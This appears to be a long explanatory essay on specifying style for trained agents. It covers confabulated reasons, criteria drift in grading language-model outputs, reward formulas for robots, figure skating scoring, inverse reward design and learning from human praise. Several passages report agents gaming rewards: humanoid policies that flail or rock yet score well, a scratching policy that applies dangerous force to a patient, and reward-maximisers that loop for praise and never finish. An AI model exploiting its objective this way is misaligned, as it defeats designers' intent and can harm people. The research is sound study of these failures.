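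In the most famous of these experiments, passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. No one mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked. This experiment is also the easiest to criticise. A commentary published with Newell and Shanks's *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) calls the set-up "a virtual invitation to confabulation", because identical stockings give people no good reason to prefer any of them. An evaluator who compares two stories, by contrast, usually has real differences to report.

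Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would matter were no better than the participants'. They accept that people report influences correctly when the influences are noticeable and plausible. A diving judge who says she gave a low mark because of a huge splash is probably right. Nearly thirty years later, Johansson, Hall and colleagues remarked in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, but that no programme of experiments was continuing its work.

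A designer can still treat evaluators' reasons as guesses and test them, as in the Updike experiment, by removing the feature that people credit and seeing whether new readers judge the work differently.

### When giving reasons changes the judgement

A harder problem arises if stating reasons changes the judgement itself. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Some students first wrote why they liked or disliked each of five jams, while the others wrote about their choice of university subject. In a version for teaching, Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel discard these written answers, and a second experimenter, who does not know which topic each student wrote about, collects ratings from 1 to 9.

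The students who had not analysed the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (a correlation of 0.55), while those who had given reasons barely agreed with them (0.11). In a second study, 243 students chose between university courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course, roughly as a grader does with a rubric. Both groups were further from expert opinion than students who did neither.

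One explanation is that people write down the reasons that come to mind most easily, such as how chunky a jam is, and then adjust how much they like it to match. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that the new attitude might be better informed. But they suggest that people often form satisfactory preferences without being asked to explain them, and that analysing the reasons can have bad consequences.

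*What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract in The MIT Press Reader from Newell and Shanks's book *Open Minded*, raises several doubts about the jam study. The students' ratings closely matched the reasons they gave, perhaps because they wanted to look consistent. Most tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have remembered the jams poorly. In an early version, five people explained their reaction to each jam right after tasting it and agreed more with the experts, but five people are too few to be conclusive. Students may also lack the vocabulary of trained tasters. Moving away from the experts' ranking is a loss only if the goal is to match it. If the goal is to learn what students like, the study doesn't show which group reported its own taste more faithfully.

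Some psychologists made a related claim, that people make better complex choices after a distraction than after conscious thought. Newell and Shanks report that many researchers failed to reproduce this, and that in an experiment with almost 400 participants, about 60 per cent chose the best option whether or not they had been distracted. *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, Dewey's review of their book, describes such failures as a main part of their case against unconscious influences. These failures don't refute the jam study, which concerned giving reasons rather than distraction, but it was a small experiment and its result is only suggestive.

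It would therefore be sensible to record an evaluator's overall preference before asking for reasons. Spangher and colleagues raise the same worry as one argument for using decisions people had already made, since people who know they are being observed tend to report the preferences they can articulate.

### Criteria that change during grading

The experiments on reasons concern judgements already made, whereas someone writing a specification has to state criteria for outputs that nobody has seen yet. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine software practitioners tried to do this for a language model that had to list up to three well-known people or things named in each of 100 tweets. Their tool proposed criteria, which they could edit, and had them grade outputs as good or bad while it looked for automatic checks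 that agreed with their grades.

Five of the nine people changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often that happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out what their criteria are by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

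Both practitioners who graded a few outputs first said that it helped, but they still refined their criteria later. The grades also did not always reflect what people thought. One practitioner twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades. A model trained on those grades would learn a standard that the practitioner had already abandoned.

People could also mean different things by the same criterion. All nine people had a criterion against hashtags. For one, this meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the output should not list Nike at all. Another wanted Nike listed without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the character "#" and suited only the second person. The first had worked out what the criterion meant only after grading several outputs.

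The study had nine developers work for up to 40 minutes each, so it can show that drift happens but not how common it is. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), a study of subject experts and lay users, also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs. It notes that they may have been fitting their criteria to the particular examples they saw. People also paid less attention to some earlier themes once they had outputs to look at, perhaps because the outputs narrowed their focus. Someone who adds a criterion may therefore have discovered something they value, or may be reacting to one odd output.

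*ValiAssist* (2026) reports that programming instructors who used a feedback tool could not tell whether a criterion would hold beyond the case that had prompted it, and hesitated to apply it widely. The system built in response shows them which other pieces of feedback a criterion matches, and lets them refine it with positive and negative examples. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes a way to find missing criteria by comparing many attempts at one task. If two attempts differ in an important way that no criterion covers, such as one using a formula where the other has a constant, the rubric is incomplete, which someone reading only the rubric might never notice.

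Human choices about criteria can improve the result. In a separate test on descriptions of Amazon products, Shankar and colleagues compared criteria that a person had confirmed with a fully automatic set. The confirmed set caught 73 per cent of the bad descriptions with four checks, and the automatic set caught 49 per cent with nine. But each set also wrongly rejected 39 per cent of the good descriptions, and on summaries of medical conversations each caught only a third of the bad outputs.

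Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle if people graded for longer, because the practitioners were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs can always prompt new changes. They compare this with the law, where courts keep revising their standards as new cases arrive. An agent in training is a hard case because its outputs change as its policy changes. Criteria that an evaluator wrote after reading its early attempts may not fit its later ones.

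## Writing a style as a formula

Engineers who train robots often write the reward themselves, as a formula that they fix before training starts. They choose quantities that a simulator can measure, called features, give each one a weight, and add them up. For a robot that is learning to walk, the reward at each time step might be

R = v + 0.5u − 0.1e,

where v is the speed along the course in metres per second, u is 1 when the torso is upright and 0 when it is horizontal, and e measures how hard the motors work. A robot that walks upright at 1 metre per second with an effort of 2 earns 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 at each step.

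### What the sum leaves open

A robot that hops along on one leg or travels facing backwards also earns 1.3 if its speed, posture and effort are the same. The reward depends only on these three numbers, so no choice of weights can give different rewards to two gaits that share them.

When the numbers differ, the weights determine how much of one quantity the agent will give up for another. Suppose the robot can reach 1.3 metres per second by throwing its arms about, with a slight lean (u = 0.9) and an effort of 3. That earns 1.3 + 0.45 − 0.3 = 1.45, so the agent will learn to flail. If the designer raises the weight on effort from 0.1 to 0.3, walking earns 0.9 and flailing 0.85. At 0.6, walking earns only 0.3, while standing still with the motors off earns 0.5. Walking beats both alternatives only when the weight is between 0.25 and 0.5, and the designer can't work out that range without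 knowing which other gaits the robot can produce. Hopping earns the same as walking at every weight.

The designer can add a penalty for each fault that turns up, such as facing backwards. Sibley's argument allows features to rule things out in this way, but a gait can avoid every listed fault and still look wrong.

For *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed 15 people without AI expertise videos of simple robot tasks, such as moving a suitcase, and asked them to write rewards that would produce the behaviour they saw. Of these rewards, 53 per cent produced the wrong behaviour, and 9 per cent were what the paper calls underspecified, meaning that they made both the target behaviour and some other behaviour optimal. Another 36 per cent worked but contained more than they needed to. In two smaller variants of the study, a third of the rewards were wrong. A style is presumably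 harder to specify, because these tasks had only six or seven relevant facts and four or five actions, and the target was a sequence of actions rather than a manner of moving.

### Walking rewards that do not require walking

Designers rarely settle on a formula at the first attempt, so they train a policy, watch what it does, revise the formula and train again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark built by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic, compares methods in which a language model does the revising. In most of them, the model writes eight rewards as computer code, the method trains a policy on each, and the results guide the next round. Five rounds give 40 policies. In one round of a button-pressing task, the eight rewards produced policies with success rates ranging from 0 to 89 per cent.

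Each task also has a reference reward, written by the people who built the task and hidden from the language model that writes new rewards. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, multiplies its terms for posture, speed and effort instead of adding them. So a robot that slides along on its back can't make up for its posture with speed, because a posture term near zero brings the whole reward near zero.

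This didn't ensure a normal gait. Of 67 learned policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward. The robots flailed, and human raters judged all nine policies unnatural. To test whether the learning process was to blame, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned a comparable reward, so the fault lies at least partly in the formulas. The rocking result is more surprising because the reward includes speed, and the robot doesn't move forward.

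The raters watched videos of the policies and marked completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task as they expected). For the humanoid tasks, their average completion mark was equivalent to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average reference score of 0.33. They mostly did not accept the behaviour as walking or crawling. How a robot moves is therefore part of what "walk" means, and a formula that leaves it out gets both the task and the style wrong. Unnatural success was less common in the study as a whole. Of 75 clips that the raters marked high for completion, 11 were very low for naturalness.

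Two of the paper's authors did all the rating. The program hid which method had produced each clip, but they knew what the study was for. They ranked clips more similarly for completion (a correlation of 0.83 over the 24 clips both had rated) than for naturalness (0.54 over 17 clips). But these samples are small, and the two raters gave identical marks slightly more often for naturalness (53 per cent) than for completion (42 per cent), so the study is weak evidence that naturalness is harder to agree on. It is better evidence that the humanoid gaits looked unnatural, because 70 of their 73 marks for naturalness were the lowest possible and the raters were highly confident every time.

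A less visible failure occurred in Assistax, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot arm helps a patient. A policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. People watching the policy could easily have missed this, because film doesn't show force. The reference reward has terms for contact force, but including them was evidently not enough, because their form and weight also determine which forces the agent avoids.

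Revising the formulas improved the policies but did not bring the formulas closer to the reference rewards. The researchers measured the distance between two rewards, where 0 means they favour the same policies and about 0.7 means they are unrelated. On ten robot-arm tasks, the distance rose slightly over five rounds for every method tested, and it had almost no correlation with how well the policies performed. Rather different formulas can evidently train equally successful policies. That is fine for a designer who only needs the task done, but success at the task is weak evidence that the formula captures the intended behaviour.

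### A ten per cent bonus in figure skating

Human performers also respond to formulas. In figure skating, the International Skating Union (ISU) gives every jump a base value, which depends on the number of rotations. Judges then grade the execution, now from −5 to +5. The scoring system drops the highest and lowest grades, averages the rest, and raises or lowers the jump's value accordingly. As in diving, the score combines a value set in advance with judges' grades of the performance.

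Until 2018, any jump in the second half of a programme also earned a 10 per cent bonus on its base value, so a jump worth 6.0 counted as 6.6. At the 2018 Olympics, Alina Zagitova of Russia won the women's event with all seven jumping passes of her free skate in the second half. Hersh counted the passes at that season's main events in *Balancing act*, a report from June 2018. Of the other women in the Olympic top ten, three put five of their seven passes in the second half and six put four there. Nine of the top ten men put five of their eight passes in the second half. At the Russian championships, three of the top ten women put all seven there.

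These counts show how skaters arranged their jumps under the bonus, but not how they would have arranged them without it. Four passes out of seven is as even a split as seven allows, so many skaters had not strongly favoured late jumps. Jumping on tired legs is harder, which gave them a reason not to move more of their jumps later.

Whether Zagitova's programme exploited the rule or fulfilled it depends on what the rule was for. Golden Skate's *2018-2019 Season*, a fan discussion thread, quotes a Canadian proposal to limit the bonus, which describes the bonus's purpose as rewarding an "even distribution of difficulties". If that was the purpose, the formula rewarded a failure, because her programme had no jumps in its first half. One fan in the thread replies that the bonus was meant to reward jumping when tired, which is what Zagitova did. The factor of 1.1 is compatible with both purposes,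 so nobody could tell from the number alone which one the rule's writers intended.

Canada wanted to limit the bonus to two passes in the short programme and four in the free skate, but the ISU's congress limited it to the last pass in the short programme and the last three in the free skate. With seven jumps worth 6.0 each, the largest possible bonus in the free skate fell from 4.2 points to 1.8. Skaters no longer gained anything by moving a fourth jump into the second half, but they did gain by saving their most valuable jumps for the end.

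In the same year the ISU also changed its weights for difficulty. At the Olympics, Nathan Chen had earned 72.41 of his 115.11 base points in the free skate from six quadruple jumps. According to Fabio Bianchetti, who chaired the responsible technical committee, falling on a quadruple jump had been worth more than landing a good triple. The ISU reduced the base value of three of the quadruple jumps by more than 10 per cent and penalised falls more heavily. It has continued to change the rules, and Golden Skate reports that free skates in the 2026–27 season are limited to six jump elements. In effect, the ISU is doing iterative reward design, with each season of competition serving as a training run.

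### A score for cheerful chairs

Nath, Jayawardana and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs*, tested how a formula for a style affects people who, unlike skaters competing for medals, are free to ignore it. They asked 353 people to design chairs on a screen, using sliders and menus for dimensions, colours and materials. Each person had to make chairs that were cheerful, dependable or unique, first without a score and then with a score from 0 to 100 that changed after every adjustment.

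For about half of the participants, the score measured how closely the chair resembled those that an earlier group had designed for the same goal. For each slider, the researchers fitted a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ to the earlier chairs. A setting of x then reduces the score in proportion to

(x − μ)² / σ².

The score adds up these penalties and similar terms for the menus. A feature therefore counts for more if the earlier designers agreed closely about it. The score is thus the kind of formula that Sibley thought could not determine whether something is cheerful, although its weights come from examples. The other participants saw a score of the same form with random settings instead of learned ones, so it was unrelated to the goal.

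People's scores rose by 19.12 points on average when the score was relevant and by 9.64 when it was arbitrary. Nath and colleagues also used the relevant formula to rescore the chairs made under an arbitrary score. The chairs got higher marks than the arbitrary score had given them, and the researchers conclude that the irrelevant score did not mislead people. They may be right, but nobody in the study continued designing without a score, so we can't tell whether the arbitrary one made the chairs worse. With the relevant score, each person's chairs also became somewhat more alike, though still far from identical.

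The formula worked least well for "unique". Participants with that goal found the relevant score no more useful than the arbitrary one. This makes sense, because a chair that resembles what most people made can hardly be unique.

The people in this experiment had their own idea of a cheerful chair and could compare the score with it. The researchers paid them by the hour and told them they could use the score as they liked. An agent in training has no separate idea of cheerfulness to compare the score with, so even if people did resist a bad score, that is little reason to expect an agent to do the same.

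### Adjusting a style or copying one

One repair is to let a person adjust the style after seeing it, as Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2023) propose in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*. They first train a model on clips that people have ranked by some attribute, such as softness of movement or step length. The model learns to estimate how strongly any clip shows that attribute. A user who watches the agent can then ask for softer steps, and the system raises the softness target and produces a new behaviour to match. In their experiments, users usually reached a behaviour they wanted after about ten rounds of feedback.

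The user never has to give a number for how soft a step should be. A person is also watching and can stop before light, smooth movement becomes limp, which helps with the problem Sibley raises. But somebody has to name the attributes in advance and collect ordered clips for each. The user has no control for a fault in the gait that has no name or that depends on how several attributes combine. Christiano and colleagues used a more general method, asking people which of two whole clips they preferred without naming any attribute.

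Another repair takes the style from recordings. In *AMP: Adversarial Motion Priors* (2021), Peng, Ma and colleagues train a simulated character with the reward

R = w₁ × task reward + w₂ × style reward.

The task reward can simply be for moving towards a target. The style reward comes from a second network, called a discriminator, which learns to distinguish brief moments of recorded motion from brief moments of the character's own. The character earns more style reward when the discriminator classifies its motion as recorded. If the recordings show people walking normally, the character should earn little style reward for hopping backwards or flailing, and the designer doesn't have to think of either in advance.

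The designer still chooses the two weights, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh an ugly movement. The recordings also set the standard, so a discriminator trained on mediocre dancers rewards mediocre dancing, and a better dancer who moves differently would get less reward. The chair score had the same problem with "unique", since it too measured resemblance to what others had done. There may also be nobody to record for a robot with six legs.

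### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another approach keeps the hand-written formula but changes how the agent interprets it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a written reward is evidence of what the designer intended, and that the agent should interpret it in light of the setting the designer wrote it for. They compare this to ordinary conversation. If someone says some of the apples are red, we infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

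Their central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the setting they have in mind:

P(written | intended) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the value, by the intended reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the design setting. The number β represents how reliable the designer is. At β = 0 the designer might as well be writing at random, and as β grows, the designer becomes more certain to write one of the best rewards available. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible intention:

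P(intended | written) ∝ P(written | intended) × P(intended).

Suppose a designer tunes a household robot's gait on thick carpet, where every footstep is silent, and writes a reward for a brisk pace, with no term for noise. The designer might have intended "brisk", "brisk and quiet", or "slow", and could have written a formula for any of the three. On carpet, the first two formulas produce the same brisk walk, and the third produces a slow one. Let a walk be worth 2 if its pace matches the intention and 0 if it does not, and let β = 1.

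If the intention was "brisk", the probability of writing the brisk formula is

e² / (e² + e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 15.78 ≈ 0.47.

The probability is also 0.47 if the intention was "brisk and quiet", because there is no noise on carpet to make a difference. If the intention was "slow", it is e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁰ + e²) = 1 / 9.39 ≈ 0.11. If all three intentions were equally likely initially, their probabilities are now about 45, 45 and 10 per cent. With a more reliable designer, at β = 3, "slow" falls to about 0.2 per cent, but the other two remain equal at just under 50. The agent therefore remains unsure about noise however reliable the designer is, because the designer had no reason to mention noise when writing a formula for carpet.

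Now the robot moves to a wooden floor, where it can stamp along briskly or step softly and a little more slowly. Suppose stamping is worth 2 if the intention was "brisk", −4 if "brisk and quiet", and 0 if "slow", while stepping softly is worth 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5 in the same three cases. An agent that takes the written formula literally will stamp. An agent that compares the worst cases, −4 and 0.5, will step softly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this sort of worst-case planning because an agent that maximised the average would in effect follow a single reward with averaged weights and ignore its uncertainty.

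The experimenters tested the method on a grid of dirt and grass that a simulated robot has to cross. Lava appears in the test setting but not in the one the designer worked with. The robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava, while the one that inferred the designer's intention mostly avoided it. Inferring the intention worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that had never encountered lava and could mistake it for the target. The experimenters chose the rewards, some at random, instead of having people write them, so the results show what follows if the assumption about designers is true but do not test that assumption.

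### Where the assumption fails

For a style, the assumption can fail even in the setting the reward was designed for. The carpet example works because the designer wanted a brisk walk on carpet. The reference reward for humanoid walking, however, gave high scores to flailing in the setting its designers wrote it for. If training on that formula also produced flailing, an agent applying inverse reward design would conclude that flailing was probably acceptable. The method protects against settings the designer did not consider, but here the designers missed what the formula allowed in a setting they had considered.

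Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the inference also cannot be expected to work unless the intended reward, or something close to it, is among the candidates, and they consider only weighted sums of features. If Sibley is right that the same feature can help one work and spoil another, no fixed set of weights on such features represents grace, and the agent would divide its belief among formulas that are all wrong.

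The model also treats a designer's mistakes as independent. The non-experts in the study by Rani and colleagues got more than half of their rewards wrong in the main experiment, so β should be low for such people. A low β accounts for random errors, but not for an omission that every designer makes because the quality is hard to put into words. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors to later work.

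Worst-case planning also makes agents avoid good options that are unfamiliar. A robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and an agent developing a style would keep to movements like those in the design setting, even when the evaluator would have preferred a new one.

Later methods require more from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several settings, and the agent infers a single intention from all of them. A formula written for the wooden floor would probably have included a term for noise, if the designer had thought of that setting. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the agent asks the designer to choose between candidate rewards, selecting the most informative questions. The designer must then judge formulas by the behaviour they would produce, which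 is difficult for anyone who can recognise a good gait only by watching it.

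## People giving reward while the agent acts

An evaluator who can recognise a good gait only by seeing it can watch the agent move, rather than judge formulas, and press one key when they like what they see and another when they don't. Researchers usually call this evaluator the trainer. Much of the research on training agents by live praise and blame dates from 2006 to 2021, and some of it used dog training as a model.

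Trainers can reward a style without describing it in words. But the agent's designer has to assume what a trainer means by pressing a key to give reward, and trainers turned out to mean several different things by it.

### Predicting the trainer's signal

One way to use the signals is to learn to predict them, as Knox and Stone proposed in *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, 2008).

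In TAMER, a trainer watches the agent and sends signals such as +1 or −1. People take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so TAMER divides each signal among the actions the agent took shortly before it. A robot that chooses an action every 33 milliseconds takes about 18 actions in that window, and each gets about an eighteenth of the signal. A model H(s, a) learns from these shares to predict the signal the trainer would give for action a in state s. The agent takes the available action with the highest predicted signal.

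The agent never adds up future rewards, so its discount factor is effectively 0. This makes sense if the trainer's rewards already account for later consequences. Someone who praises a crouch before a jump is judging the crouch by what it leads to, so the agent doesn't need to work that out itself.

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris. By its third game, the agent was clearing more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times faster than the best agents that learned without a trainer. This shows that people can teach an agent quickly, but because Tetris has a score, it doesn't show that they can teach a style. Style may be harder to teach because TAMER attaches each signal to a fraction of a second, whereas the grace of a somersault can depend on how its beginning and end fit together.

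### Rewards for things not yet done

TAMER treats a reward as a judgement of what the agent has just done. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested whether trainers use reward that way. In the study, 18 people taught a virtual robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. They used the mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to show that a reward was about it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback, and the learning algorithm ignored which object people had clicked.

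Fifteen of the 18 people rewarded the empty bowl or the empty baking tray while it was still on the shelf in front of Sophie. There was nothing to praise about an empty bowl on a shelf, so Thomaz and colleagues conclude that people were trying to guide Sophie to pick it up. But the algorithm credited the reward to Sophie's last action. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had used last.

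The interface may have encouraged people to use object rewards to guide Sophie's next action. The instructions described a click on an object as "this is what I'm talking about", which could refer to the past or the future, and some participants said they never understood what object rewards did. But others said in interviews that they had meant to point out the next object. Many people stopped using object rewards when they seemed to have no effect. Participants also gave more rewards per action as training went on, apparently because they saw that Sophie was learning. All but one eventually taught her the task.

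On average, 69.8 per cent of the rewards were positive. Most people gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was doing badly. They may have wanted to encourage her, or they may have stopped giving negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to them.

### Praise that stops an agent from finishing

*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports the same bias toward positive reward. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the 46 had trained Tetris agents that could not clear even ten lines in a game.

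Generous praise does little harm to an agent that looks only at the next signal. It can ruin one that plans ahead. Suppose a trainer gives a robot +1 for each step towards a door and −0.5 for each step away, and the episode, meaning one attempt at the task, ends when the robot reaches the door. One step from the door, the robot can finish and collect 1. It can also step back and forth for ever, collecting −0.5, +1, −0.5, +1 and so on. With a discount factor of γ, this is worth

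−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²).

At γ = 0.9 the loop is worth 0.4 / 0.19 ≈ 2.1, so a robot that maximises its return never goes through the door. The same is true whenever γ is above about 0.82. Sophie's discount factor was 0.75, which would make this loop worth only 0.57. But designers who write a task reward in advance rarely choose a discount factor below 0.9.

The trainer has judged every step correctly, and the error comes from adding the judgements up. A heavier penalty for stepping away would break the loop, and at γ = 0.9 any penalty above 0.71 is enough. But the trainer would need to notice every such loop and know how much the robot discounts future rewards.

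Knox and Stone checked how often real trainers create loops. They took models of the rewards that 19 people had given in mountain car, a task in which a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and trained new agents to maximise the predicted rewards. With no discounting (γ = 1), all 19 agents performed as badly as possible, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. These agents also collected more predicted human reward than agents that reached the top.

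The 19 people had been training short-sighted agents and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently, so in a second experiment people taught agents that already used the discount factor being tested, in a maze of 30 squares. Success still fell as the discount factor rose, and 35 of the 42 trainers gave rewards that created at least one profitable loop. People did adapt to some extent, since most trainers of the most far-sighted agents gave more punishment than praise. But half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still created a loop.

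### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to make the agent short-sighted. At γ = 0, the robot compares +1 for going forward with −0.5 for going back, and goes through the door. But it learns only which action the trainer approves of in each place, not the purpose of the task, so the trainer has to supervise every part.

Another remedy is to treat the task as continuous. When the robot reaches the door, the program returns it to the start, where it continues to collect reward. If every step towards the door earns +1, walking there repeatedly is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, far more than the 2.1 from the loop. In the maze, this change let agents with a discount factor of 0.99 do about as well as short-sighted ones.

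The far-sighted agents also learned something about the goal. Of the 19 that people trained successfully with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 could reach it from each of ten squares off the usual route. When Knox and Stone blocked that route, nine of the 19 found another way. No agent with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

But the algorithm achieved this by recalculating the value of every square about 40 times per step, which is feasible for 30 squares but not for most real tasks. Many practical algorithms concentrate on situations close to the agent's current one. With one of these, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. Knox and Stone suspect that the praise was again responsible, because it makes familiar squares look better than squares the agent has never evaluated.

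A trainer could also make every signal negative. Subtracting 1.5 from each would give a reward of −0.5 for a step towards the door and −2 for a step away. The robot would then hurry to the door to end the negative rewards, but any other ending would stop them too. If the door is ten steps away and a pit is one step in the wrong direction, then at γ = 0.9 the total discounted reward is about −3.3 for reaching the door and −2 for falling into the pit, so the robot would choose the pit. Knox and Stone rejected this remedy because it assumes that every ending is good, when the trainer should decide that. They recommended short-sighted agents for the applications of the time and continuing tasks for research.

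### Reward to collect or a message to read

A loop that earns repeated praise does harm only if the learner tries to maximise praise. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used such loops to find out what trainers assume about learners. A learner might maximise reward, or it might treat each signal as evidence of what the trainer wants and apply Bayes' rule to it, much as inverse reward design does with a written reward.

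Suppose a trainer praises 90 per cent of correct actions and 10 per cent of wrong ones, and the learner initially gives turning left a 50 per cent chance of being correct. After one praise for turning left, that probability rises to 90 per cent, and after two it is about 99 per cent. More praise makes this learner more certain, but gives it no reason to go back and earn the praise again.

In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback to virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dogs were supposed to walk up a path to a house and keep out of a garden. Each person saw every possible step once, each time made by a different dog, and responded on a scale from an electric shock to a few treats. A trainer who expected dogs to maximise reward should have avoided creating loops, meaning circuits that earn a positive total reward, but 36 of the 39 people created at least one. On a scale from −1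 to 1 per step, a six-step circuit along the path and back through the garden earned 1.20 on average. The researchers checked the result against people's opinions about what a dog would put up with, such as whether it would accept two scoldings to get four praises. In an earlier report by Ho, Littman and colleagues, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, only one person's pattern of feedback suited a learner that maximises reward.

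When Ho and colleagues had people give feedback on a purely physical scale (shocks and treats), 36 of 40 created loops, as did 35 of 40 using a purely verbal scale (scolding and praise). The rates were similar even though physical feedback might seem like an incentive and verbal feedback like a message.

In a further experiment, people who saw a dog exploit a loop of rewards did not reduce the rewards for steps along the way any more than other trainers did. The 180 participants each trained one of six kinds of learner, four that maximised reward and two that read feedback as messages. All six kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the message-readers reliably learned to enter the house. The reward-maximisers went back for more praise. A simulated trainer that punished mistakes and rewarded only arrival succeeded with all six, so the task itself was teachable.

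These experiments show more clearly what people do not do than what their messages mean. In the first, 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the message theory predicts. Another 16 also rewarded dogs for walking along the path in the wrong direction, which fits neither theory. Trainers also praised less over time. After a dog had performed perfectly for seven days, the circuit's average value was 0.19, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

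Reading feedback as messages might also be the better way to learn. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, point out that a learner who only wants praise has no reason to continue once the praise stops. A student who learns from a mentor's praise that short sentences make good writing can keep writing them after the mentor stops reading. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* describes the related finding that people expect harmless punishments to work as well as harmful ones if they convey a message.

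### What silence means

Trainers often give no signal. Some praise good actions and ignore bad ones, while others respond only when something goes wrong. Peng, Loftin and colleagues, in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, represent these habits with μ₊, the probability that a trainer withholds praise from a correct action, and μ₋, the probability that they withhold punishment from a wrong one.

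A trainer who never misjudges an action might stay silent after 10 per cent of correct actions (μ₊ = 0.1) and 90 per cent of wrong ones (μ₋ = 0.9). If an action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, it is 90 per cent likely to be wrong given that this trainer stayed silent. With the two values reversed, it is 90 per cent likely to be right. If both values are 0.1, silence gives no information about whether the action was right.

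Recording silence as a reward of zero therefore misrepresents what many trainers mean. One of Peng and colleagues' algorithms, I-SABL, infers the trainer's habit during training. If the correct action is already known in some situations, the algorithm can use the trainer's responses there to interpret silence elsewhere. The researchers report that algorithms which account for these habits can outperform those that ignore them. The model assumes that a trainer's habit stays the same throughout a session, but the falling praise in the dog experiments suggests that it may not.

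### Praise for getting better

Trainers also take the learner's current skill into account. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had people train a virtual dog that behaved badly, acceptably or well in its first two attempts. In the third attempt, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave its first step an average of 9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if acceptably and −10.8 if well. A model such as TAMER's, which predicts one signal for each state and action, cannot fit all three averages.

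MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the average return from following the current policy throughout. Suppose a clumsy turn is worth 0, a passable one 5 and a graceful one 10. To an agent that nearly always turns clumsily, the trainer gives about +5 for a passable turn. Once the agent nearly always turns gracefully, the same passable turn gets about −5, and the graceful turn gets almost nothing because it is now normal.

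The dog experiment supports this only in part. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, so the acceptable dog should have received a neutral response, but it received the lowest average of the three. People evidently compared the dog with its past behaviour, but they also seem to have been annoyed that it had not improved.

The team's algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has no model of the trainer. It uses each signal f to change the policy directly:

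change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, π(s, a) is the probability of the action, ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely, and α sets the size of the change. Praise makes the action more likely and blame makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for how rarely the agent tries unlikely actions. If the trainer gives no feedback, θ stays the same, so the trainer can stop praising a habit without causing the agent to unlearn it.

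With TAMER, a small reward can make an agent abandon a behaviour it has already learned. MacGlashan and colleagues gave a wheeled robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove off. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so the model lowered its predicted reward for staying still until it fell below the prediction for driving forward.

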